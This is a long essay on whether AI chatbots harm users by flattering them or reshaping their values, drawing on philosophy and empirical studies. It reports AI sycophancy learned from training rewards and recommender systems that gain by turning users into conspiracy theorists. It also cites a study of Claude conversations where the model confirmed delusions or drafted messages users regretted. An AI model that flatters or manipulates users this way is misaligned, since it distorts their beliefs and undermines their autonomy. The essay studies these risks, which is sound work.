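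The last difference is small, and the researchers had chosen dilemmas in which uncritical support could have bad consequences. Still, the flattering chatbot would have looked like the best of the three if judged by ratings taken after each chat. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

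Other evidence suggests that ordinary flattery does less damage than these results imply. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot, make choices about matters such as investing money and sharing it with strangers. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. Yet compared with people who had no chat, those who talked to it moved away from their first inclination and did better on questions with correct answers. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. A more flattering version of the chatbot had a smaller benefit, and people found it less useful and enjoyable.

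This is probably because the chatbot also gave people information they had not considered. That is easier in an investment problem than in a quarrel, where the chatbot hears only one side. People also do not always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the human ratings that developers use to train models. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. A highly rated answer may therefore be flattery or good advice.

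### Preferences that adapt to poor options

Approval may be a poor guide even when it is sincere and lasts for years. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor options. He meant adjustment that people don't notice, as distinct from deliberately learning to want less.

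Martha Nussbaum gives a more serious example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a desert region of India who were badly undernourished and had no reliable clean water. They had not felt angry about this until a government programme showed them their lives could be different. Nussbaum concludes that satisfied preferences can't be the measure of how well someone is doing, and proposes a list of things every person should be able to do and be, including being healthy and forming relationships. Tessa might be a milder case. If she came to prefer her AI partner after years of miserable dates, she may be content only because she has stopped hoping for anything else.

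One objection is that this idea lets outsiders overrule anyone whose life they would not want. Almost everyone adapts to limits, and giving up on becoming an astronaut is usually healthy. Elizabeth Barnes points out that the same reasoning would let people dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. When a disabled woman says her life is good, a critic can answer that she has merely adapted, and nothing she says could prove otherwise.

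Serene Khader tries to meet this objection in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She treats a preference as suspect only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give it up in better conditions. She also warns against assuming that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. A woman who eats less than her husband may know that she deserves more but need his support. Khader wants outsiders to talk with such people and help improve their options, which also tests whether they would give up the preference. If Tessa had easy chances to meet kind and interesting people and still preferred her AI partner, there would be much less reason to call her preference adaptive.

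### What Harold's case would need

Harold's contentment counts for more than a good rating after a chat, because it has lasted and he also functions well. To find out whether he is really better off, we would need other evidence collected over at least a year:

- His mood and satisfaction with life, measured at random moments as well as just after the chatbot has praised him.
- The views of his family, friends and workmates, who may notice costs that he doesn't.
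- What he gives up for the theory, including money, sleep and time with other people.
- His reaction when he uses a chatbot that doesn't praise him.

Even a complete record of Harold's year could not show how he would have fared otherwise. A trial could help. It would give some amateur scientists a flattering chatbot and others a candid one, and leave a third group to work alone. The results would only be averages, but they could show whether people like Harold usually end up happier when a chatbot praises them.

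If the record is good and the trial shows no loss of happiness, a hedonist should conclude that Harold has probably suffered no harm. A desire theorist would also ask whether he wants to know if his theory is wrong. If he sincerely doesn't care, his mistake does him little harm by the desire theorist's standard. But most people who work on a theory of gravity want it to be true. If Harold does, and a candid chatbot would have kept him just as happy while teaching him real physics, then the flattering one left him worse off than he could have been, even though he enjoyed every weekend.

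## Should the old preferences or the new ones judge the change?

Ingrid approves of how eight months of chats changed her, but her earlier self would have hated the change. On the invented numbers used earlier, the harm is 4 by her old values and zero by her new ones. Adaptive preferences don't explain the disagreement, since nothing suggests that she settled for poor options. The chats helped create the values Ingrid would use today to judge whether she is better off. But letting her earlier self decide would leave the judgment to someone who had never tried the new life and doesn't have to live it.

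### Choices that change the chooser

Two cases in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) support opposite answers. In the first, a young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that she should regard a husband without them as someone else. Many readers feel that she should refuse if he does ask in middle age.

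In the second case, a man's strongest wish when he was young was to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later stopped wanting it. Now he has no interest in poetry. Hardly anyone thinks he should write poems for the sake of his younger self.

Moral ideals may keep their authority longer than personal ambitions, but this doesn't settle the nobleman's case, because the older man may have moral ideals too, such as providing for his children. Treating him as a different person from his younger self also makes it hard to see why he should repay the younger man's debts.

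In *Big Decisions* (2017), an essay that dates from 2006, Edna Ullmann-Margalit says she thinks decision theory suits only middle-sized decisions, just as Newton's laws work for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. A big decision, such as whether to have children, changes the beliefs and desires that a person would use to make it. She tells of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy. In her view, such cases offer no firm basis for a rational choice.

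Some people knowingly choose a change like this, some convert, and others drift into it through small steps. Ingrid seems to have drifted, since each time she decided only to have one more chat.

If Ullmann-Margalit is right, though, it is hard to say that a woman who joins a violent sect has chosen badly, as long as the sect changes her enough. *Aspiration*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Agnes Callard's book of that name, suggests another weakness in Ullmann-Margalit's view, which is that it tacitly separates a person's reasoning from what she does afterwards. Someone learning to love opera keeps judging as she goes, and Ingrid had eight months to try out her new values and reconsider.

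The philosopher L. A. Paul adds a problem about knowledge. In *Choosing the self we want to be*, she describes a couple deciding whether to have a baby, which they can't undo and which will change who they are. In a passage from her book that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she argues that people who have never had a child can't choose rationally by imagining what it would be like and rating how good it would be, though she doesn't say that the choice can never be rational.

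One objection to Paul is that people can watch their friends become parents and read surveys of parents' happiness. These sources can't tell a particular person how they would change, but patients routinely accept treatments based on averages, and few people call them irrational. Paul's problem also mainly concerns people who haven't yet changed. Ingrid has now lived both ways and knows what each is like, yet she still has no neutral standard for comparing them.

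### Weighing past, present and future selves

Perhaps only a person's values at the time of choosing should count. A post on the Oxford University Press blog tests this idea with a Disney World pass that becomes valid when the buyer turns 80. On that view, someone who loves Disney World now would pay a lot for the pass, even though they can expect to care very little about the park at 80.

Counting only the later values also has problems. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" (ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options), proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person, after clear and informed thought, would later judge themselves better off. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that a nudge which changes people's values can pass this test simply because it changed those values.

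*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates this with someone who prefers to remain child-free. The government nudges him into adopting a child, he comes to love the child, and he is glad of the nudge. Asking people both before and after the change does not always solve the problem. Pettigrew describes a second person who slightly prefers parenthood beforehand and still prefers it afterwards, even though becoming a parent makes her value her whole life much less.

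| Person and time | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| First person, before | 12 | 8 |
| First person, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Second person, before | 120 | 128 |
| Second person, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, on whose behalf the present self decides. For each possible life, the person takes the value that each self living that life would give it, multiplies it by a weight for that self, and adds up the results. Suppose that both people give their present self a weight of 3/4 and their future self 1/4:

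First person, as a parent: (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38

Second person, as a parent: (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99

If they stay child-free, their values don't change, so those lives score 12 and 120. The first person should adopt and the second should not. On this view, a nudge is legitimate if the weighted scores favour it both before and after.

The second result is sensible, but the first depends heavily on the figure of 128. Adoption would win even if the future self had a weight of only 1/29. Anything that makes people wildly enthusiastic about their new lives will therefore tend to pass the "before" half of the test, however it produced the enthusiasm. Pettigrew lets people ignore a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but a manipulated self may be contented without holding such values. He also concedes that outsiders will find the weights hard to discover, and that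 many people have never set any. He would forbid a government to nudge those people towards ends they would not have set for themselves, because that would give a powerful body too much control over what citizens want.

### A model in which preferences can change

Parfit doubted that people can judge their lives from outside time, since they make every judgement at some particular moment. An AI system's designers face a similar problem when they decide which of a user's judgements the system should try to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe it with a model called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

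- *S* is the set of situations that the outside world can be in. The situation at step *t* is *s*ₜ.
- *Θ* (the Greek letter theta) is the set of states of mind that the person can be in. The state at step *t* is *θ*ₜ, and it includes anything that affects how the person rates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions that the system can take. The action at step *t* is *a*ₜ.
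- *T* is the rule that gives the chance of each next situation and state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action.
- *R*_θ is the reward function. It gives the score that a person in state of mind *θ* would assign to an action and its result.

The usual version of the model has one fixed reward function, but here the system's actions can change the person's reward function.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. His scores are:

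| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Each version of Bob also cares what the system does when he is the other version. The original Bob wants the system never to show him the content, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist wants the system to show it in every case, so no policy is best by both sets of scores.

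Suppose that the designers decide to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment:

total = *R*_θ₀(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + *R*_θ₁(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + … for as many steps as the system plans ahead

The original Bob scores the first step, so showing him the content gets −100. That action turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each later step +100.

| Steps | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
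|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 × 10 = 30 | −100 + (2 × 100) = 100 |
| 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 | −100 + (9 × 100) = 800 |

A system that plans two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that plans three or more steps ahead does best by accepting the one bad score and converting him. The original Bob would have scored ten steps of conspiracy content at −1,000, but the system counts his opinion only once. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

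The argument that 800 is the right answer because Bob really enjoys the content that much assumes that a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. Carroll and colleagues give another example, in which this assumption has an odd result. A person's original self gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the changed self gives 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, but the system keeps influencing the person until the last step because the changed self gives both options higher scores.

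### Letting the initial preferences decide

If the system judges every step by Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone, which seems right. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he later recovered and asked for it to stop, the system would carry on and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, because his new wishes wouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences from time to time might not help, since by then he may ask for more of the same.

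A therapy chatbot that served its user's initial preferences could have this fault. If the user started out approving of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot might encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Judging by initial preferences doesn't necessarily protect a person from change, either. In an example adapted from Parfit's poet, Derek wants above all to write poetry, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him to become a poet, and he comes to hate being one. The plan succeeds by his initial standards, but he is now miserable at every step.

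### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to turn people into easier scorers |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
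| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in a bad starting point |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves the person would have become without the system | It still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how their preferences would have developed | Often the system can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | It still favours clickbait, and the system is less capable |
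| Privileged reward | That of one version, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | That of every version the person could become | Often the system can only do nothing |

The last of these is the most cautious about harm. Every version of the person must find the system's policy at least as good as inaction, and no other policy that meets this condition may be better for one version and at least as good for the rest. This can still allow some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided would be worst, so the system may encourage either career. But for Bob, and for anyone else whose possible selves disagree sharply, the system must not intervene.

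Every objective in the comparison therefore either permits unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful. The examples are small and invented, so they show that these objectives can fail, but not how often they would. But the model also makes the designers' task easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes that they know all of a person's possible preferences and how these would change. Real designers would have to guess.

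### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. A nudge energises her, and she then rates nudges +100 and being left alone −100. Once energised, she even wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, although she knows she won't like it then.

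Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and the actions change her state of mind in the same way. Yet many people would welcome the change in Diana and deplore the one in Bob. A rule based only on the scores and transitions must treat the two cases the same, so if it prevents Bob's change, it also prevents Diana's.

One objection is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, since conspiracy content is usually false and exercise is usually healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. Adding truth and health to the model also creates a more basic problem for anyone who hopes to define harm by preferences alone. Truth and health matter here whichever version of Bob or Diana does the scoring, so they are a standard that doesn't come from either version's preferences.

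Even Diana's case is open to dispute. She may have good reasons to rest, and a trainer that ignores her refusals is paternalistic.

### A limit on how far preferences may move

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran's *Constructive Alignment*, the proposal to cap an AI system's influence on its user's preferences, does add such standards. Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will inevitably affect what people want, and that this isn't bad in itself. Their system would aim at the user's wellbeing, which it can only estimate, within five conditions. One is the cap. At each step, designers estimate:

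gap = distance between the preferences expected with the system and those expected on a reference path

No single gap may exceed a maximum, and the sum of the gaps may not exceed a budget.

Ingrid's case shows how much depends on the reference path. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she rates the importance of her independence at 2 out of 10 before the chats and 8 after eight months, and that all changes happen at a steady pace.

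| Reference path | Her rating after eight months on that path | Gap in month eight | Sum of the monthly gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long talks with anyone | 3 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Long talks with a good human counsellor | 7 | 1 | 4.5 |

With a budget of 10, the chats exceed the limit on the first path and stay well within it on the second. This is the baseline problem again, for preferences instead of wellbeing. Kanwal and Tran mention that a human tutor might set the standard for educational software. They also admit that a path without intervention is a poor standard when a person's preferences already reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. A system that helped someone stop wanting heroin would rightly change their preferences a great deal.

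The formula counts a lasting gap again at every step, so even a small permanent change would eventually use up any fixed budget.

The other four conditions look at the kind of change and not just its size:

- Inner coherence: the system must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
- Reflective endorsement: when the person looks back at the end, they must not be too dissatisfied with how things went compared with a readily available alternative.
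- Epistemic integrity: the system must not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. Moral disagreements don't count as errors.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system's estimate of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Epistemic integrity can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy content would probably make his beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't affect hers. Reflective endorsement alone could not, because Bob, now a conspiracy theorist, is delighted with how things turned out. Using several conditions together is therefore better than choosing one version of the person as the judge. But Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how much conflict or regret to tolerate, and how large the budget should be. They present the proposal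 as a starting point, and anyone using it to decide a real case would first have to make those choices.

### What this means for Ingrid

Pettigrew's method gives a result between the two Ingrids' verdicts. The life with the chats contains both of them, and on the earlier numbers the old Ingrid scores it 3 and the new one 8. The life without them contains only the old Ingrid, who scores it 7. With the weights from the parenthood examples, the life with the chats comes to:

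(3/4 × 3) + (1/4 × 8) = 4.25

That is 2.75 below 7, so the chats harmed her. But today's Ingrid might reasonably give 90% of the weight to her new self, which makes the total 7.5 and the harm zero. The chats would fail Pettigrew's test, which requires approval from both points of view. They would also fail ParetoUD, because the old Ingrid would rather the chatbot had done nothing.

If the earlier self could veto the change, we would also have to condemn many good teachers and most of the friends who ever talked someone out of a prejudice. So we shouldn't conclude that the chatbot should have refused to discuss how to live. But the later self's approval can't be decisive either, because then a manipulator thorough enough to secure that approval could never do any harm.

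Some facts about Ingrid would help us judge the change, but they wouldn't settle which version of her is right. If the chatbot told her falsely that her parents were hiding money from her, her new values may rest partly on a mistake, and she might revise them if she found out. If she still feels guilty every Sunday, she still holds some of her old values, even if she approves of her new life.

It would also help to look for losses that both the old and the new Ingrid recognise. Missing church is a loss only by her old values. But suppose the chats led her to stop speaking to her sister, whom she loved before them and still loves. Both Ingrids would count that as a loss, even though the new one approves of the change as a whole. The estrangement doesn't prove that the chats harmed her overall, because the new Ingrid may think her independence outweighs it.

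## When is a changed belief or value still the person's own?

Ingrid would judge her eight months of chats one way by her old values and the opposite way by her new ones, and neither version of her is neutral. The autonomy test offers a way around this because it depends on how she came to hold her new values and whether they are now her own. Nobody invents all their values, and Ingrid got her old sense of duty from her parents and her church. So we need to know which influences leave a person in charge of her life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction are clear threats to autonomy, but disagree about why.

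### Endorsing a desire

People have desires about their desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't. Harry Frankfurt argued in an influential 1971 account that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it through these higher-level desires. On this account, an addict who hates his craving does not govern himself when he gives in to it, but one who has no objection to his craving does, even if he couldn't resist it.

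One problem is that the higher desire may need approval too, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later answered that it is enough to be satisfied with one's motives, feeling no "restlessness or resistance" towards them. This stops the regress but makes the test easy to pass. Thomas Hill describes a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, moves to a new city for his job, and counts her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. She has no mixed feelings about any of this, so on Frankfurt's account her deference seems to be autonomous, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

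A more serious problem is that manipulation can produce the endorsement as well as the desire. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) imagines an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer. The next morning she acts on her new values and fully approves of them. Frankfurt accepted the consequence, writing that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". He was discussing moral responsibility, as Mele is, but the example is also a problem for his account of autonomy.

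Gerald Dworkin tried to exclude such cases by adding a second condition, procedural independence. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice 1999) quotes him as requiring that nothing influence the person's endorsement in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual". This is the right kind of condition, but it doesn't tell us which influences make an endorsement alien.

Mele gives more specific conditions. He argues that people are not responsible for an act if their earlier values ruled out even wanting to do it, they were responsible for having those values, recent manipulation without their consent suddenly reversed those values, and any real ability they now have to act otherwise comes only from the new values. Ingrid's case is different, because her values changed over months and she chose to have each chat. But Mele claims only that these conditions are enough to rule out responsibility,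 not that they are required, so a slower and gentler influence could still be objectionable.

He also doubts that people need a history of the right kind. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, she could be responsible for her first act. It may therefore be enough that a person's history contains nothing of the wrong kind. This standard is more realistic for ordinary people, few of whom could show that they acquired their values by careful reflection.

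### Asking how the value arose

John Christman made the history of a desire part of his definition. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out his three conditions:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
3. The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

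In later work, Christman asked whether people would feel alienated from a desire if they reflected on how they came to have it. Feeling alienated could mean judging the desire to be bad or reacting to it with distaste. We could test this by showing Ingrid her chat history and any instructions the developer gave the chatbot, and seeing whether she still stands by her new values.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons* objects that the reflection is only hypothetical. People could count as fully autonomous without ever having asked what a good life is, as long as they would have approved of their commitments if they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a different objection from Paul Benson. An 18-year-old student does well at university and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right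 look", and spends a lot of time and money on her hair and body. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she probably would not have resisted them even if she had watched herself absorbing them. Similarly, if the chats changed Ingrid deeply enough, she might read the whole record and feel only grateful.

### Responding to reasons

Other philosophers think self-government depends on being able to recognise good reasons and act on them. Susan Wolf gives the example of JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up admiring his father and wholeheartedly adopts his values. JoJo would probably count as autonomous under Frankfurt's test, but Wolf thinks he is not free, because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong.

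This approach explains why evidence is different from hypnosis, since someone who believes something because of good evidence will tend to drop the belief if the evidence turns out to be bad. But people can also govern themselves badly. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even if he is too jealous to weigh the evidence properly, he is still the author of what he does. The approach also risks treating everyone with the wrong values as unfree. If Ingrid's priest thinks that she has good reason to put her parents first, he could conclude that her independence isn't really her own choice, and her feminist friends could have said the same about her earlier devotion.

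We can avoid this by looking at how people reason instead of whether they reach the right answer. A person then governs herself if she can examine her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and change them when they don't fit. On this view, someone whose education left her unable to question her own attitudes is under the control of whoever educated her. A clever enough manipulator could get around this test too, by leaving a person's ability to reason intact and changing the beliefs and desires she reasons from.

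### The part that other people play

All these accounts concentrate on one person's mind. Feminist philosophers have pointed out that people learn to think for themselves from parents, teachers and friends, and have developed relational accounts of autonomy. Some of these accounts hold only that relationships help or hinder the ability to govern oneself, while others make social conditions part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for instance, argues that a slave can't be autonomous, whatever her state of mind, because she has no real power over the course of her life.

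Several of these accounts also require self-respect or trust in one's own judgement, which would explain what is wrong with the deferential wife. Andrea Westlund adds that to be autonomous, people must be prepared to answer to others for their commitments. On her view, a wife who could defend her deference when a friend challenged it might be autonomous.

The main danger in judging that someone's values are not their own is condescension. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, Muslim women in India who live in partial seclusion and veil in public. They know this limits their education and movement, but they value the standing it gives them. Narayan warns against treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy", and would count a normal adult's choice as autonomous unless someone has literally coerced her. Her standard protects people from meddling, but it would also count most choices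 shaped by the subtler influences that worry people about chatbots as autonomous.

Relational accounts are useful for Ingrid's case because they bring in the rest of her life. If she discussed her new ideas with her sister and friends, and they argued back, the chatbot was one of several influences on her. But if the chatbot taught her to distrust everyone who disagreed, it may have weakened the relationships she needed to form her own view.

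### What counts as manipulation?

Manipulation can involve guilt trips, nagging, threats to end a friendship, or gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on yours. Philosophers have struggled to say what these have in common. We usually notice nagging, so manipulation isn't always hidden. It doesn't always bypass reason either. For example, a politician might quote scripture he doesn't believe in so that religious voters will think he is one of them. This depends on their ability to draw conclusions.

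Robert Noggle proposed the most influential account of manipulation in 1996. On his account, to manipulate people is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions depart from ideals that the manipulator accepts, such as that beliefs should be true and that emotions should suit the situation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the view of manipulation as trickery and grants that it covers many standard cases, but rejects it. Marcia Baron thinks of manipulativeness as a vice, a tendency to steer other people too much or in the wrong ways because one doesn't respect them as capable of deciding for themselves.

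Both accounts depend on the manipulator's state of mind, which makes sense when the manipulator is a person. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines Alice, who feels insecure after an evening of looking at pictures of her friends at parties. Her friend Brandon messages her to suggest a concert, and she agrees because of her mood. Brandon hasn't manipulated her, since he didn't know how she felt.

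But suppose that a social media algorithm has learned that people like Alice click on concert advertisements after seeing such pictures, so it shows her one of the pictures. Graff finds it hard to say who intends to manipulate her. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions of their own, and a company's public statements are a poor guide to what it intends. Its employees may not have intended or even foreseen the effect. Whether algorithms have intentions is even more controversial. The same difficulty arises when a chatbot flatters its users because users rewarded flattery during training.

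Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest considering why an influence occurs instead of what anyone intends. On their view, an influence can be manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to affect people the way it does. Brandon would have sent the same message whatever Alice's mood, but the algorithm shows the advertisement at that moment because it works. A chatbot's flattery could also meet this condition if the chatbot flatters because flattery won approval. Graff thinks this is an improvement but worries that we often can't explain why a complex algorithm produced a particular output.

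### Asking about the risk to autonomy

Graff therefore proposes to set aside the question of whether the influence is manipulation. He argues that influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. He compares this to negligence. A landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos wrongs them whatever he intended, and we needn't prove that the asbestos caused a particular tenant's cancer.

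He explains the risk by combining two conditions for autonomy: people can act on good reasons, and their decisions fit their wider commitments and plans. An influence can threaten either condition in a particular situation, or erode the underlying ability to meet it.

| | Acting on good reasons | Keeping to one's own commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **In a particular situation** | False or misleading claims pass for good reasons | A passing mood makes a reason tempting that doesn't fit the person's plans |
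| **Over time** | The person becomes worse at telling true claims from false ones | The person loses the self-confidence to form plans and stick to them |

The condition about commitments matters because an influence can offer a good reason and still interfere with them. Alice wants to spend her evenings learning French. Going to a concert instead is reasonable, and one concert makes little difference. But if an app exploits her insecurity every evening, she may never learn French, and may eventually stop thinking of herself as someone interested in languages.

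Graff wrote about social media, and he illustrates the risk with examples but doesn't measure it. His proposal suits AI developers, because they can often predict how a system will affect users in general without knowing any user's plans. It is less useful for judging an individual, because even if a chatbot put its users' autonomy at risk, we would still have to find out whether Ingrid lost any. Graff also measures the loss against how autonomous people would otherwise be, which requires choosing a baseline.

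### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of value

Graff accepts that autonomous people change their commitments as they learn, but he says little about how to tell a healthy change from an unhealthy one. Nora Ammann addresses this question in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays on AI design. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A chatbot that always steered Ingrid back to the values she had in the first week would fail the second requirement.

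Ammann judges whether a value change is legitimate by the process that produced it, not by whether the new values are good. In her examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, and spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. A recommendation algorithm shows Finley one jazz video after another, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann thinks that Daniel's change is legitimate, that Elsa's is not, and that Finley's has features of both. She gives the most weight to how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it.

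Some changes that seem acceptable could fail this standard. A reader of Ammann's essays compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Someone might want to cross, and be glad afterwards, despite having had no chance to turn back. Ammann accepts that her standard would sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but she fears that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse. She presents the standard as a starting point and still wants to test it on parenting and education. Children don't direct how their parents shape their values, but few people would call every upbringing illegitimate.

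### The dispute over brainwashing

People have argued before about whether someone's new values were really their own. The journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950 to describe political indoctrination in Communist China. The idea seemed to explain why 21 American prisoners refused to go home after the Korean War. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had been through Chinese "thought reform" for a book he published in 1961. Their captors had controlled what they heard, exhausted them and made them confess repeatedly. Yet few of the Westerners he met were still committed to Communism after their release.

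In the 1970s, critics applied the idea of brainwashing to new religious movements such as the Unification Church. Nobody had imprisoned the church's recruits, who were mostly young adults, but some changed so quickly that their parents barely recognised them. Some families hired "deprogrammers", who seized adult converts, held them for days and argued with them until they gave up their faith. This could look like a rescue if the converts had been brainwashed, but otherwise it was kidnapping. In 1995, an American jury awarded nearly $5 million to Jason Scott, a member of a Pentecostal church whom deprogrammers had held against his will.

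In the 1980s the American Psychological Association set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion under Margaret Singer, a psychologist who often testified against new religious movements. In May 1987 one of the association's boards rejected the task force's report, saying it "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" required for the association's approval. The board also said it didn't have enough information to take a position on the issue, though opponents of the brainwashing theory have often cited the rejection as proof that psychologists had refuted it.

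Research on conversion gave the theory less support than its defenders had hoped. *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), by the sociologist Eileen Barker, studied more than 1,000 people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in Britain. About 90% did not join, and most of those who joined left within two years. In a 1965 study of an early group of the church's American followers, John Lofland and Rodney Stark had found that people tended to convert after they had made close friends in the group and had few strong ties outside it. These findings look more like the result of ordinary social influence than of an irresistible technique.

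These findings are good evidence against the idea that the church could convert anyone it liked, but weaker evidence about those who stayed, because a method that fails with nine people in ten might still overwhelm the tenth. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued in the 1990s that researchers should use the concept to study why members find it so hard to leave, not why they join.

American courts found it easier to handle a narrower complaint, that a group had deceived its recruits. Some of the Unification Church's recruiters had hidden their affiliation until newcomers were already attached to the group. In 1988 the California Supreme Court allowed two former members to pursue fraud claims on this basis. A court can decide whether someone lied to a recruit about who was recruiting them without deciding whether the recruit's mind was still free.

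### What 1.5 million conversations show

Researchers now have records of the influence itself, which those who studied conversion rarely had. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their values, or their actions don't fit their values. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations. In tests, more than 95% of the main model's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

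A single conversation seldom reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment, meaning features that could lead to it. The researchers compare this to a visit to the doctor, where the patient depends on the doctor for both information and treatment. That dependence creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interests.

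| What could be distorted | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to Claude across the board | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

The most common kind of severe potential was the potential to distort reality, found in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

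Users usually asked for this. They asked whether they were in the wrong or what to text back, and seldom objected to the answers. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But most of those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

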